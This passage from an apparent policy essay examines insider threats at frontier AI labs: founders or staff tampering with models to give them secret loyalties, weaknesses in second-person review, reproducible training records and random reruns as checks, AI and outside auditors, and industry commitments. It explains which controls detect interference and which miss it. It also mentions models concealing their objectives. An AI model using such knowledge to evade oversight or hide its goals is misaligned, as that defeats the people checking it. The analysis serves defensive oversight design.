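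In February 2026 Anthropic also set a goal of keeping central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. The searches could cover founders as well as interns. Their value depends on who receives the alerts and how quickly they act. By xAI's own account, nobody there read the logs of an engineer's copying for 17 days. Alerts about the Responsible Scaling Officer should go to someone else, as the 2024 policy required for staff complaints about his conduct, which went to a board member.

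### Stopping theft and stopping tampering

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a lab could probably keep from stealing its weights:

| Level | Attacker the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
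| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's insider, who first appears at SL3, is a member of staff working against the lab's rules. A lab at SL4 should in theory be protected against such a person, but a founder may be able to change the rules, dismiss the security chief or present her actions as company policy. She would also rarely need to steal the weights, because giving a model a secret loyalty means changing it in place. A lab could have excellent protection against theft and hardly any against such changes.

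The SL5 Task Force, which is working out how labs could reach the top security level, treats staff vetting and monitoring as one of its main areas, alongside machines, networks, buildings and suppliers. A state that cannot break into a lab's computers may recruit someone who works there, so SL5 has to protect against much more capable insiders than SL3 does. Vetting would help least with founders, because they usually joined before it began and the people who do it work for them.

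Protecting model weights from theft can also increase dependence on key people. RAND recommends reducing the number of people who can access the weights. This makes theft harder, but it may also mean that fewer people get to practise on the largest models. A lab can avoid some of this by letting deputies work on a running model through tools that prevent copying.

### When only one person understands the change

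Second-person review works only if the second person could notice a problem. Suppose McCandlish's equivalent at an imaginary lab proposes to remove one source from the pretraining data and raise the weight of another. A reviewer who doesn't understand the data can check that the request came from the right person, that it has a stated reason and that the code runs, but she can't tell whether the reason is true. She will nearly always approve, because refusing would delay a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars and she would have to explain why to someone who knows far more than she does.

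Adding reviewers doesn't solve this. Suppose, for illustration, that a competent reviewer notices a harmful change 60% of the time and an uninformed one 5% of the time. With one competent reviewer, 40% of harmful changes get through. With three uninformed reviewers, 86% do (0.95³). The lab would need 18 uninformed reviewers, judging independently, to do as well as one competent one. In practice they would all ask the only expert, the person who made the change, to explain it.

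Reviewing a founder is also difficult because even a competent reviewer may depend on her for promotion, pay or a place on the next project. The reviewer's knowledge is then of little use unless someone outside the founder's control can back a refusal.

### Deputies, reruns and auditors

A trained deputy is the most direct fix, but she probably learned the work from the person she is checking, so she may share that person's blind spots and feel loyal to them. The lab should therefore choose her itself and have her report to someone else. It could also test whether she catches errors by planting some in the changes she reviews.

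A lab can also check work it doesn't fully understand by making it reproducible from records. The training system would store a fingerprint of every batch of data it used, along with the code and settings. A second team could then confirm, with little computation, that the data matched the approved list. It could also repeat a stretch of training from a saved copy of the model and see whether it got nearly the same weights.

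Repeating a whole frontier run would cost too much, so the team would have to repeat a random sample. If somebody had interfered with 10 of a run's 1,000 stretches, repeating 100 at random would catch at least one of the 10 about 65% of the time, and repeating 10 would do so about 10% of the time. Random checks are therefore good at detecting interference throughout a run but poor at detecting a single brief change, for which a lab needs the fingerprints and the logs.

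Reproduction has a limit that is the reverse of the one the Fogbank engineers ran into. If the record includes a harmful ingredient, the second team will reproduce it. Reruns show that the researcher did what she recorded, but somebody still has to judge whether that was acceptable. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, the checks that found planted examples were those on the training data, so the data should have its own reviewer.

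AI may be able to do part of this review, since it can read every change and has no career interest in the outcome. But Anthropic warns in its filing that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It also reports that models have become better at concealing their objectives. The person under review may also oversee the training of the reviewing model. A lab could reduce that conflict of interest by using another company's model, but it would then have to show its code to a rival.

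Outside auditors do not owe their careers to a founder, but they need expertise and access. People who can judge a frontier training run mostly work at the labs, so an auditor may have to hire former lab staff or borrow experts from elsewhere. Anthropic has said it will accept evaluators who work inside the company, according to Mowshowitz, but it believes most other measures to pace AI development require the industry to act together. The dispute over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR at OpenAI suggests that auditors should not depend on one employee's willingness to talk to them.

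An auditor also needs to report to someone who can act. Barings had competent auditors who described the danger accurately, but the managers they told did nothing. At Anthropic, the natural recipient would be the board's safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both, according to loops, who worked out Liddell's case by elimination. The founders cannot vote them out, and either member could ask why nobody was competent to review a change without knowing how to train a model.

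### What six companies have promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. These dates follow from voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

As reported, the commitments do not mention founders, senior researchers or dependence on individuals. An internal safety team reports to the same executives as everyone else, and a company can hire an auditor by the end of the month without deciding what the auditor may see. The commitments could still help, because an auditor who examined a lab's access lists would soon find out whether a founder had an exemption, even an unwritten one.

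The standards for internal controls are the most likely place to address dependence on key people, since controls are supposed to specify who approves what. The standards could require each company to show its auditor who, other than the change's author, was competent to reject each major change in its latest training run. For some changes there may have been nobody, and a company that had to report this every year would have a reason to train someone.
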